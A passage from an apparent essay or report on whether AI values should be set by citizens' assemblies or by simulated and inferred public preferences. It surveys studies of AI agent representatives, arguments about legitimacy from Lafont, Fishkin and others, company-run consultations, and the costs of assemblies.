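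When a developer needs a single statement, the voting rule again determines how much protection minorities get. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, point out that the rule used by the Habermas Machine can let a slight majority override everyone else. They propose a proportional veto, under which 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In tests with preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the usual voting rules sometimes chose statements that such groups would have blocked. But the veto's strength depends on which alternatives the model writes. If most of them insult the same minority, that minority may not be able to block an insulting one.

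A statement that suits everyone may be too vague to use. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement for ten discussions on their platform, with two language models as judges. The platform's own method, in which agents propose and rank statements, represented participants best, but the judges gave it 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on its statements. They gave a model told to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about how much this specificity reduced representation. One found the specific statement more representative than a plain summary in 26% of comparisons, the other in 87%.

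*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) presents a newer system that needs only the length of the list and some text about each person. A developer could use comments that people wrote for another purpose, but every rating would then be an inferred preference.

### Agents that speak for a person

Anthis and colleagues tested agent representatives that are meant to supply the exchange of arguments missing from a list of statements. Each agent asks the person it represents three questions. Five agents then discuss the topic under aliases, which hide the age and status of the people they represent. Each sends one message per round, and a separate agent, the Policy Writer, redrafts the policy.

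The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents. The people represented were simulated from invented life stories. Some of the resulting policies were imaginative, such as the 35 that protected AI agents from being penalised for reporting problems. But 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, and the Policy Writer ended every discussion at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. A group of real people would be unlikely to agree that quickly, and the agreement may reflect the behaviour of language models more than the merits of the rules.

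To force some disagreement, the next experiment asked each group to divide a budget among four priorities. For AI and privacy, these were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. The measure of influence was how close the group's budget came to what the represented person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum over priorities of the gap between the person's share and the group's share)

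If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group gives each one 25, the gaps add up to 40 points and the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 simulated deliberations, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the person's preferred figures. Speaking later in each round also increased their influence. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no detectable difference. The underlying model also mattered. Of the five used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least. A further 6,000 deliberations using only Google's Gemini models confirmed the other effects and provided estimates of their size. The estimates for message length and cooperation assume that each effect is constant across its range.

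| Difference | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the group at all | 6.2 |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred figures instead of no figures | 2.5 |
| Exaggerating the preferred figures instead of stating none | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

The first row compares the person's own group with other groups that discussed the same topic. Having an agent brought the policy about 6 points closer to what the person wanted, and a talkative agent gained more than 1.5 times as much as a terse one. Two people with the same opinion could therefore have different influence if only one knew how to instruct an agent. Organisers could reduce this difference by fixing the length of messages and rotating the speaking order, much as Stanford's platform caps speaking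 turns. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, since some people have good reason not to compromise.

### What people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, on topics chosen at random:

- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents that played invented people.
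- In the agent process, an AI agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone, using that interview and four simulated ones.

When participants compared the three processes at the end, their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a questionnaire that people answered after each process, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. Agents closed only a little over half of the gap on the final comparison, and about 40% on ratings given during the processes. Anthis and colleagues also report that agents closed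 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, on which agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly.

Since the other discussants were always AI agents, the study did not test a human assembly. In direct discussion, one person talked with four chatbots, and some participants found it hard to keep up. Talking with a nurse who has cared for dying patients, or a neighbour who votes the other way, might be much more rewarding, or more stressful. Participants who were asked to compare the agents with a discussion among people were evenly split, but they had not taken part in a discussion among people during the study.

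Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. This suggests better predictions would not remove that preference. Some wrote that they had no agency in the discussion or that their agent had been "steamrolled". They may have valued taking part for its own sake, which an agent cannot do for them.

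### Interviews and demographic profiles

Earlier evidence that a model can stand in for citizens comes from Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on half of the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from attributes such as age, education, location and political orientation.

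The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule which assumes that people always choose their own side's policies. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't help. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for non-graduates. An assembly of such agents could therefore have a perfect demographic balance and still represent some members worse than others.

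The models were also useful for estimating the views of the whole group. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%. The benefit was much smaller for larger samples. Changing which attributes the profiles included made little difference, so the model may have learned mainly which policies were popular with everyone. The group estimates improved more when Gudiño and colleagues also gave a model some of each person's own choices than when they gave it only demographic profiles.

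This fits Park and colleagues' finding that interviews predict an individual's survey answers considerably better than demographic attributes do. What the interview covers also matters. On Low and colleagues' platform, agents' opinions were more alike when written from stored notes than when written after an interview about the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 for notes and 0.649 for interviews, where 1 means practically identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

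Only 33 opinions were based on interviews, and the people who gave them may have held more varied views to begin with. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, since an agent could express a distinctive view that the person it represents does not hold. None of these studies built both kinds of agent for the same people and put them in the same discussions. Researchers could do this fairly simply by interviewing several hundred people, building one agent from each interview and another from each person's demographic record, and asking each person which agent had better represented them in the discussions, without revealing how either was built.

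Even if agents based on interviews and agents based on demographic data performed equally well, a 70-year-old widow in Leeds could correct an agent that had interviewed her about euthanasia, but she might never learn that one had been built from her census record.

### Whether an agent can change its mind

Suppose the widow tells her agent that an assistant should never give a verdict on euthanasia. In the discussion, another agent argues that dying people may find a neutral answer evasive and cruel. Her agent can keep her position, change it, or go back and ask her. In a real assembly, she would judge the argument herself.

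Language models are poor at judging whether an argument would change a particular person's mind. Leike listed simulating changes of mind among the technical difficulties of his proposal. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted during a debate towards the model's existing bias. An agent might therefore give way to an argument because it fits that bias, even if it would not persuade the person the agent represents. A developer can make agents less cooperative, but this makes them more resistant to arguments in general, without improving their predictions of which ones would persuade the people they represent.

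In the study of 746 people, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when agents spoke for them. The 1.5-point difference is statistically significant but small. Much of the change in both cases could be ordinary variation in how people answer surveys, because the study had no group that answered twice without going through either process. People may reconsider almost as much when an agent speaks for them, perhaps because of the interview, but the agent starts the discussion from the views they held beforehand.

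One remedy is to let people correct their agents. Low and colleagues sent users a weekly email about something their agent had done, with a link for correcting it. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform's own system revised one. A revision did not show whether the agent had made a mistake or the person had changed their mind. A correction usually updated the agent's notes for future discussions, but the agent's past contributions to similar discussions did not change. The more discussions an agent joins, the more work its user has to do to correct it.

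Researchers could use data from the direct discussions to test whether a model can predict how people's budget preferences change. The data include each person's preferred budget before and after the discussion, and what the other participants said during it. If a model could not predict the changes, developers would have little reason to trust an agent's concessions.

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* recommends simulated deliberation as a complement to existing processes, to support human judgement rather than replace it. For example, the organisers of an assembly on euthanasia could run a hundred simulated discussions beforehand and look for arguments missing from their briefing. This could help even if the agents changed their minds for unrealistic reasons, and it would do little harm, because the assembly's members would still hear the arguments and judge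 them for themselves.

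## Whether either method confers legitimate authority

Even if a simulated panel gave exactly the answer on euthanasia that a real panel would have given, someone who disliked the answer could still ask why it should settle how an assistant treats them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) describes two kinds of reason for accepting an AI system's judgement on a contested moral question. One is that the judgement is probably correct, which is why passengers defer to a pilot. The other is that it came from a fair procedure, which is why people accept the result of an election they lost. Arguments for involving the public rely on both kinds of reason, and each kind needs different evidence.

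### Whether the public would decide better

In July 2025 Steingrüber and Baum examined the case for letting the public, rather than experts, choose an AI system's values, and found that every part of it still needs defending. Some of the arguments are that public choice leads to better outcomes, because people may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may be biased against groups that few of them belong to. A defender of expert rule can reply that people sometimes vote against their own interests, and that a fair comparison must consider expert rule at its best.

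Another argument appeals to the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns an odd number of voters, n, who choose between a right answer and a wrong one. If each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(majority is right) = sum over k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is 55%, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters over 99.9% of the time. But if p is 45%, those figures fall to about 16% and less than 0.1%.

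Neither method fits the assumption of independence well. Members of an assembly hear the same briefing, so a misleading one could bias them all in the same direction. The problem is worse for simulation, because a thousand citizens simulated by one language model share its mistakes. Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that AI agents would think as differently from one another as the people they represent do.

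The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumption is in tension with the usual motive for democratic alignment, which is uncertainty about whether moral questions have right answers. Experts could also vote among themselves and claim the same benefit.

Even if moral questions have right answers, nobody can check a moral judgement the way engineers check a face-recognition system. In Schuster and Kilov's example, a system trained on enough labelled photographs of Barack Obama can recognise him in blurred ones, and testers can confirm this because they know who is in each picture. The same system may fail on clear photographs of Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if it has seen too few of him. With a contested moral question, nobody can tell which case applies. If most raters were wrong, collecting more ratings would only reinforce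 the error.

Experts have the same difficulty. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from the judgements of one professional ethicist. It could not learn from two who disagreed, and there is no accepted test of which ethicist is the better judge. Neither side can therefore use the argument from outcomes to claim a general right to decide how an assistant should discuss euthanasia. The argument works better on narrower points, since palliative-care doctors know what the drugs do, and people who have nursed a dying parent may know more about how it feels when an assistant refuses to answer.

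### The right to a say

Other arguments hold that the people affected have a right to a say even if experts would choose just as well. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version concerns coercion. An AI shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat does not order its user to eat vegetables, but it stops the user from doing something because of somebody else's values. To build a case for democratic alignment on this, its supporters have to show four things:

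1. An AI system's values can coerce people.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Rule by experts could neither prevent it nor justify it.

Whether an assistant coerces anyone depends on the alternatives. A supermarket that sells only vegan food coerces nobody if there is another supermarket nearby, and a user whose assistant won't explain the law on assisted dying can try a different assistant. There are several to choose from, and Harvard Gazette reports that Microsoft published its own code of conduct for AI in September 2026. But having several companies to choose from helps little if all their assistants handle a question the same way, and it doesn't help a patient whose hospital chose the assistant or a relative who never uses one.

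The second step relies on uncertainty about morality but treats the wrongness of coercion as fairly certain. Its supporters can reply that people are surer of some moral claims than of others. A harder problem is that experts could justify their choices using decision rules designed for moral uncertainty. One such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", weights each moral view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose a developer gives 70% to a view that scores a refusal to discuss euthanasia at 5 and a neutral explanation at 4, and 30% to a view that scores them at 1 and 9. The refusal has an expected score of 3.8 and the explanation 5.5, so the rule selects the explanation, although the likelier view scores refusal slightly higher. This result still depends on somebody deciding that the first view deserves 70%.

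For the third step, Steingrüber and Baum raise a bootstrapping problem. Any democratic procedure has rules, such as equal votes or inclusive discussion, that rest on values some people may reasonably reject. A vote meant to justify values therefore needs a separate justification. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could decide how much weight to give each group's preferences, but someone would first have to decide who sits on the council. Another worry is that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a bare minimum. The high threshold in Anthropic's 2023 exercise had this effect, selecting principles that were hard to oppose. Someone must then fill in the rest, which again risks coercion.

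As for the fourth step, experts could prevent coercion as anyone else could, by making sure people can choose among assistants with different values. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone. They favour combining the two, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned.

Their analysis shows how much supporters of democratic alignment have left unproved, but it does not establish that experts have a better claim to authority. Expert rule has a bootstrapping problem too, because someone has to choose the experts. A procedure that counts everyone equally at least doesn't require people to agree first on who is wise.

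### Why a forecast does not replace an election

If a model correctly predicted every vote in a general election, cancelling the election and installing the predicted winner would put the same person in office, but without a mandate. Voting authorises the winner to act and obliges the loser to leave. Voters can also withhold their votes, or change their minds on the last day to punish a party that took them for granted. They would lose that power if officials could act on the forecast instead.

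The same objection applies to inferred preferences, however accurate they are. An estimate that 46.5% of people support a rule describes opinion, but nobody has made a decision. Schuster and Kilov extend the objection to people who supply moral judgements as training data. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of drug abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, voters know the proposal and how their votes will count. If people instead judge hundreds of imaginary transplant cases and a model learns a policy from their answers, they can't know beforehand what that policy will be, or afterwards how they affected it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that such people have not voted in any ordinary sense.

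Steingrüber and Baum reply that training data only build values into a system, and that the public could vote on those values first. Both points can be right. A citizens' assembly that votes on a written rule for discussing euthanasia knows what it is deciding, but one that only rates a model's replies is closer to the people in the transplant example. Showing the assembly how the trained model behaves, and letting it reject the result, would remove much of this difference.

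Lazar and Manuali identify six values that democratic institutions serve. The table applies them to the two methods.

| Democratic value | Citizens' assembly | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Equality: everyone has the same standing in the decision | An equal chance of a seat, as far as the lottery achieves it | Each group counts in proportion to its size, but nobody acts |
| Authorisation: people grant power and can hold its users to account | Only if the public or its representatives gave the assembly its task | None |
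| Participation: people exercise civic virtue by taking part | For members | None |
| Conciliation: opponents find compromises, and losers have reason to accept defeat | An open vote and published reasons can help | Depends on whether losers can check the method |
| Transformation: people change their views by engaging with others | For members | A prediction of it, at best |
| Collective intelligence: people pool what they know | Yes, including knowledge that nobody had recorded | Limited to what is in the data |

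On conciliation, Lazar and Manuali mainly object that language models are opaque. Anyone can recount a majority vote, but the losing side can't inspect how a model reached its result, and running the model again may give a different one. Someone might also have manipulated the model. These objections apply less to poststratification, because an analyst can publish the survey, the census table and the formula, and opponents can repeat the calculation. A developer who wants the losing side to accept an estimate therefore has a reason to prefer poststratification, even where a language model is slightly more accurate.

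Lazar and Manuali also argue that agents built from people's earlier answers treat those people's preferences as fixed. Letting the agents discuss an issue over several rounds could partly solve this, but the people themselves would still not have met anyone who disagreed with them. Lazar and Manuali doubt that agents would come up with the new proposals that people produce by taking part in politics. For these reasons, they want to keep language models out of formal decisions and use them instead to help citizens find information, translate it and follow public debate.

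A legislature could pass a law allowing a published statistical model to set an assistant's minor defaults, with a right of appeal and a vote on renewal every two years. The model's estimates would then have some authority, much as regulators do when parliaments delegate it to them. But that authority would come from the legislature's vote, and a more accurate model without such a law would have none.

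How much legitimacy matters depends on the decision. Lazar and Manuali accept that democratic values matter much less in setting a chatbot's conversational habits than in using the coercive power of the state, and they see little harm in experimenting with those habits. An estimate of public values is probably enough to decide how often an assistant should use bullet points. Deciding what it may tell a dying patient about the law is more serious, particularly if the patient has few other sources of information.

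### Lafont's objection to assemblies

A defender of inference can point out that an assembly also leaves out almost everyone. In a country of 50 million adults, a panel of 100 gives each adult a one in 500,000 chance of a seat. If the country held 1,000 such panels a year for 50 years and nobody served twice, nine in ten adults would still never serve. Those people have not voted on the result, and they can't remove the members who decided it.

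In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) develops this into a general objection, arguing that giving mini-publics the power to decide would make a political system less democratic, even if the decisions improved. Supporters value an assembly both as a filter, which turns raw opinion into considered judgement, and as a mirror, which reflects the population. Lafont argues that neither feature can justify giving an assembly power without undermining the other.

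If deliberation is justified because filtering opinions produces better decisions, there is no obvious reason to insist that the panel mirror the population. A panel might do better with some foreign experts, or without members likely to be biased, as in jury selection. If considered judgement deserves power and raw opinion does not, it is also hard to explain why the whole population should vote in elections, where nothing filters its opinions.

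A weekend of briefings may leave the assembly's members thinking differently from everyone else, which would weaken the argument that people should trust the assembly because its members are like them. An outsider who supported a proposal beforehand can't tell whether the briefings would have changed their mind too. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont describes asking them to accept the result anyway as blind deference, and distinguishes political, reflective and informational forms of it. A developer could reduce people's ignorance by publishing the briefing and the members' reasons, but outsiders would still be deferring politically if they had no way to overturn the decision.

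Lafont thinks mini-publics can strengthen democracy, provided they don't decide on everyone's behalf. An assembly on euthanasia, for example, might publish its reasons and challenge both the company and the public to answer them.

Other theorists have tried to meet the objection by involving more people, and Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Democracy without Shortcuts* summarises several of their proposals. Mark Warren suggests holding many mini-publics, so that people can follow those on the issues they care about and choose to trust the rest. Ronald van Crombrugge describes an assembly that citizens start by petition, accompanied by a public consultation and a parliamentary debate. Either proposal would give people outside the assemblies some control, but following dozens of assemblies about AI would take a lot of time.

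### Fishkin's answer, and whether a simulation could give it

James Fishkin, who designed the deliberative poll, answers that a good sample shows what the public would think under good conditions for considering the issue. Governments will act on some picture of public opinion, and he thinks they should prefer the informed one. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on replacing the state pension with individual investment funds. Support among participants fell from 69% to 29%, because on reflection most did not want to carry the investment risk themselves. People who did not take part can judge that reason for themselves, so they need not follow the poll blindly.

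This is a good reply to the charge that outsiders can't know why the panel changed its mind, but it doesn't give them any control. Fishkin accepts that a sample is only second best because it lacks mass participation. He prefers Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which everyone could join discussions like those in a deliberative poll. If nearly everyone took part, few would have to defer to a panel, but no country has tried it.

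Fishkin's argument also raises a problem that he did not need to consider for human panels. If a panel matters because it shows what everyone would think, a simulation that predicted this equally well would seem to have the same claim to authority, since both are evidence about a judgement that nobody can observe directly.

One difference is that a panel provides stronger evidence than a simulation, because its members actually deliberated. Developers can check a simulation only by comparing it with such panels, and the simulated South Korean poll failed that test. This difference could shrink as models improve. If a simulation matched fresh panels on a hundred new questions, its answer to the next question would be at least some evidence of what a panel would conclude.

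The methods also differ in the reasons they provide. Japanese participants rejected the funds because they feared the risk, and they could be questioned about it. A model can state the same reason just as clearly without anyone having feared the risk. Members of a real panel can also refuse the task. They can complain that the briefing is slanted, demand another option or walk out, and the organisers would have to explain this publicly. A developer could program agents to object, but would also decide which objections they could raise and could rerun the simulation if it disliked the result.

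So the forecasting argument supports both methods to the extent that each predicts well, but gives neither authority. An assembly has an additional claim only if people have entrusted it with the question, or if its members' reasons persuade those outside it. Otherwise, Lafont's objection applies to both the assembly and its simulation.

### Judging people by group statistics

Some people object to inferring preferences from demographic data because they think treating a person as a typical member of a group wrongs that person. Bioethicists have debated a similar question about patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly only 68% of the time.

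In 2014 Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. The program would estimate which treatment a patient would most likely want, based on characteristics such as age, sex and religion and on surveys of what people with those characteristics choose. Relatives and doctors would consider the estimate together with everything else they knew. If the estimates were right 80% of the time, following them would give 12 more patients in every hundred the treatment they would have chosen, compared with following relatives' guesses. The predictor might also spare families some of the strain of deciding.

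Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2018 that using the predictor resembles deciding a trial on "naked statistical evidence". Suppose 1,000 people watched a show and only 100 paid. Any given spectator is 90% likely to have sneaked in, yet most people think a court should not fine someone on that figure alone, because it contains no information about what that particular person did. Sharadin concludes only that anyone troubled by such a verdict should also be troubled by treating a patient according to what similar people choose.

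Other critics say that the predictor ignores patients' freedom to differ from people like them, and relies on facts that those patients would not count as reasons. A woman might refuse a ventilator because of how her husband died, but she is unlikely to refuse one because she is 70. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and Wendler reviewed these objections in 2022 and concluded that they do not justify rejecting the predictor. One argument for the predictor is that an unconscious patient can't choose under any method, and a son's mistaken guess is no more the patient's own decision than a program's. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would use a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records. This would address the objection about group statistics better than the objection that the patient did not choose.

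Even if it were more accurate than relatives, a predictor based only on group averages would be consistently wrong about people who differ from their group, whereas relatives' errors are partly haphazard. Schuster and Kilov make a similar point about self-driving cars. Human drivers sometimes endanger pedestrians to protect themselves, but a fleet of cars with that policy would make the risk systematic.

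The medical case for predicting a patient's wishes rests on doctors being unable to ask the patient. A company that wants to know how a 70-year-old widow in Leeds would like its assistant to discuss euthanasia can usually ask her, or at least a good sample of people like her. Saving money is a weaker reason for not asking than a patient being unconscious. The case for inference is stronger for people who cannot answer, such as those with advanced dementia, though their relatives and carers may know things that their records do not show.

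The strength of the complaint about being treated as a type also depends on how the company uses the estimate. In a national total, the widow's age group contributes 30% support and 70% opposition, and nobody claims to know which side she is on. The complaint is much stronger against an agent that argues in her name, or an assistant that adapts its answers to her presumed opinions, because both assign her a view.

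### When losers accept a decision

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as fair. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested what increases it. Their 181 American participants voted on raising the minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic applicants priority over foreign ones. The researchers then showed each participant a decision that went against their vote.

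The experiment randomized two things. About half of the participants had given an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions. About half explored a display of other people's positions, which a model had predicted from those people's interviews, and could hear recordings of them describing relevant experiences. The table gives the effect of each in standard deviations so that the measures can be compared.

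| Outcome | Seeing and hearing others | Giving an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | No significant effect |
| Trust in the decision | +0.71 | No significant effect |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 | No significant effect |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | +0.51 |

The display's effects on people's willingness to abide by the decision and on their feeling heard fell just short of statistical significance. The display did not detectably change their views on the policies, so they seem to have trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it.

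Feeling heard was not enough to produce acceptance, so companies that hope an AI interview will satisfy people may be disappointed. The display also raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, compared with 0.71 among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing.

These results concern paid volunteers and decisions with no consequences, so people might react differently if a real rule went against them. To make each defeat look convincing, the researchers selected the people in the display so that their average opinion matched the announced result. Supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Participants therefore came to trust majorities that the researchers had arranged. That was reasonable for an experiment,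 but a company could use the same technique to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. Ratings of trust or fairness, including the high ratings some people have given AI agents, can't establish that a decision was rightfully made.

The experiment suggests that an assembly should show outsiders the people who disagreed with them and let them hear those people's reasons. A simulation could generate equally moving voices, but the participants in this study heard real people. One participant said that hearing their own recording had helped convince them that the profiles were genuine. If people later discovered that the voices were invented, they might trust the result less than if they had heard nothing.

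### Who commissions the process and may ignore it

*Governing AI through character* (Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, *Frontiers in Sociology*, September 2026) is probably the most detailed study of how a company divides authority over an AI system's values. The researchers chose 14 of Anthropic's public documents for close reading from a set of 130, including the 2023 exercise in public input and the constitution of January 2026. They conclude that the company "delegates judgment without delegating sovereignty". Claude may interpret reasons, disagree and refuse as a conscientious objector, but Anthropic writes and amends the constitution, decides which objections are legitimate, and can retrain or withdraw the model.

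Vulpe and colleagues call the arrangement "constitutive but not representative". The documents define the roles of Claude, its users and the company, but the people affected have no power to make or change the fundamental rules. Participants in the 2023 exercise influenced a text but had no authority over how it was used.

The model's approval can't supply the missing legitimacy. Anthropic hopes that Claude will recognise the constitution's values as its own, and earlier Claude models helped to draft the text. But Anthropic also trains Claude on that text, which helps to shape the perspective from which Claude judges it. A developer that used its own model to simulate the public's approval would face a similar problem.

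The study interprets a small, deliberately chosen set of texts from one company, so it can't show how staff weigh public comments in private. Its central claim doesn't depend on that, however, because the constitution reserves final authority to Anthropic. Vulpe and colleagues also cite a comparison of Claude's answers with survey data from 90 countries. Claude's answers were closest to those from northern Europe and the English-speaking countries, and on many questions they fell outside the range of every country surveyed. A private document with worldwide effects may therefore carry the values of a fairly narrow group, intentionally or not.

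A Lawfare commentary on Anthropic's constitution raises the question of where the power to confer constitutional authority lies, since the word "constitution" has strong political overtones. Jonathan Zittrain noted at Harvard that Anthropic openly acknowledges its constitution does not come from the governed.

Company-run forums have attracted similar criticism. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, and *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines their purposes, designs and outcomes. Some critics call such projects "democracy-washing", meaning that a company looks democratic while keeping control. The companies have not claimed to be replacing governments. According to Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes*, OpenAI described its 2023 funding for public input as a complement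 to regulation, and said that AI needs strong public oversight. That fairly describes a consultation, but OpenAI remains free to ignore the results.

A company can ignore the results of either method, but an assembly is harder to ignore without embarrassment, even when it has no formal power. A company that dislikes an assembly's recommendation has to reject the stated judgement of people who can complain to journalists. If it dislikes an estimate based on demographic data, it can adjust the model or leave the figure unpublished, and the people whose views it estimated may never find out.

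A company could give up some of its control by letting an independent body choose the questions and the experts, and by promising beforehand to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Participants could reconvene to judge those reasons. Frazier's proposal for a citizens' council goes further, because companies that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the constitutions the council selected. Most Americans would still have no vote on the council's choices, and people in other countries would have no seats on it.

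Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through the AI companies' own platforms, which already reach enough people. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, and no government can contact so many people so quickly. A consultation on this scale would partly answer the complaint that assemblies exclude nearly everyone. But it would create another conflict, because the companies would deliver the questions, and possibly summarise the answers, in a consultation about their own power.

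Some decisions should probably not be left to any process a company runs. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* discusses how the American military kept using Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets during strikes on Iran in March 2026, despite a government-wide ban on the model. The article credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company had. But it argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI helps select bombing targets, and that the decision should not depend on one chief executive's courage. An assembly convened by Anthropic could have advised the company on what to refuse, but it could not have bound the military or a competitor willing to take the contract.

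## Cost, speed, privacy law and manipulation

Even a company that promises to follow an assembly's recommendations has to pay for the assembly and wait for it to finish. In-person deliberation is often limited to 100 to 200 people, and Fulay and colleagues note that an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000 from Parliament and two charitable foundations. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members, met for seven long weekends and cost more than €5 million.

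### What the money buys

Members' pay is a small part of the total cost. Climate Assembly UK gave each member £150 per weekend. For 108 people over the four weekends originally planned, that comes to about £65,000, or an eighth of the budget. The table uses assumed prices to show how a 100-person assembly meeting for four weekends in one language might spend the rest.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
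|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 20,000 letters at £1.50, plus £20,000 to select and support members | £50,000 |
| Payment | £150 per member per weekend | £60,000 |
| Travel, rooms and meals | £350 per member per weekend | £140,000 |
| Facilitation | 15 people for eight days at £500 a day, plus £40,000 for design | £100,000 |
| Experts and briefing | 20 speakers at £500, plus £40,000 for writing and review | £50,000 |
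| Translation | None | £0 |
| Total | | £400,000 |

Doubling the number of members would roughly double the cost of members' pay, travel and table facilitators, but the briefing would cost the same. A second language would need perhaps ten interpreters, two for the full assembly and two at each of four mixed tables. At £600 a day each, they would add £48,000.

### The European Citizens' Panel

The European Commission's Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which ended on 22 November 2026, shows what an assembly across many countries involves. It discussed how to strengthen democracy, and AI was one of its topics. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places across all 27 member states. Organisers then drew the panel from those who were interested, taking account of gender, education, occupation,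 and whether they lived in towns or the countryside.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 22 May to 7 June | Door-to-door visits |
| Session 1, Brussels | 18 to 20 September | Share experiences and choose priorities |
| Session 2, online | 16 to 18 October | Develop proposals with experts |
| Session 3, Brussels | 20 to 22 November | Finish the recommendations and vote |

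The panel took six months from the first recruitment visit to the final vote, but its members met on only nine days. More than three months passed between the end of recruitment and the first session. A developer could save much of that time by recruiting panel members before it has a question for them.

*European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*, by Missions Publiques, describes a panel whose 150 members could each speak their own language, with interpreters covering 24 languages. Missions Publiques ran the panel with a German firm, Ifok. Twenty-four languages make 552 possible directions of translation (24 × 23), so interpreters at large meetings often work through a shared language. If members sit in groups of 12, the organisers also need 12 or 13 facilitators and enough interpreters to cover the languages in every group. The European Commission buys facilitation, recruitment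 and logistics under separate contracts, which makes the full cost hard to work out.

The Brussels Times reports that the members produced 23 recommendations, which the Commission says will inform its work. The wider public also contributed ideas through more than 500 local events and an online platform. The members had nine days, which is less than half a day per recommendation, including the time they spent learning about the subject. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, assessed the first three European panels of this kind, held in 2022 and 2023, and called for more time, better framing of the questions and more independent experts. With between five and six people per country on average, the panel might notice that Poles and Portuguese see a question differently, but it could not measure the difference.

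### The price of an estimate

Simulated answers are cheap. If it cost a fifth of a penny for a language model to answer one question as one person, simulating 1,000 people on 100 questions would cost £200. Including the transcript of a long interview in each prompt might raise the price to 4p per answer, or £4,000 in total.

Collecting evidence from real people costs far more than the model. Interviewing 1,000 people for two hours each, about the scale of Park and colleagues' study, would cost £30,000 at £15 an hour. A separate survey to check the predictions might cost £10,000. If the developer repeated both every six months, they would cost £80,000 a year.

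The cost per question is roughly

cost per question = F/N + c

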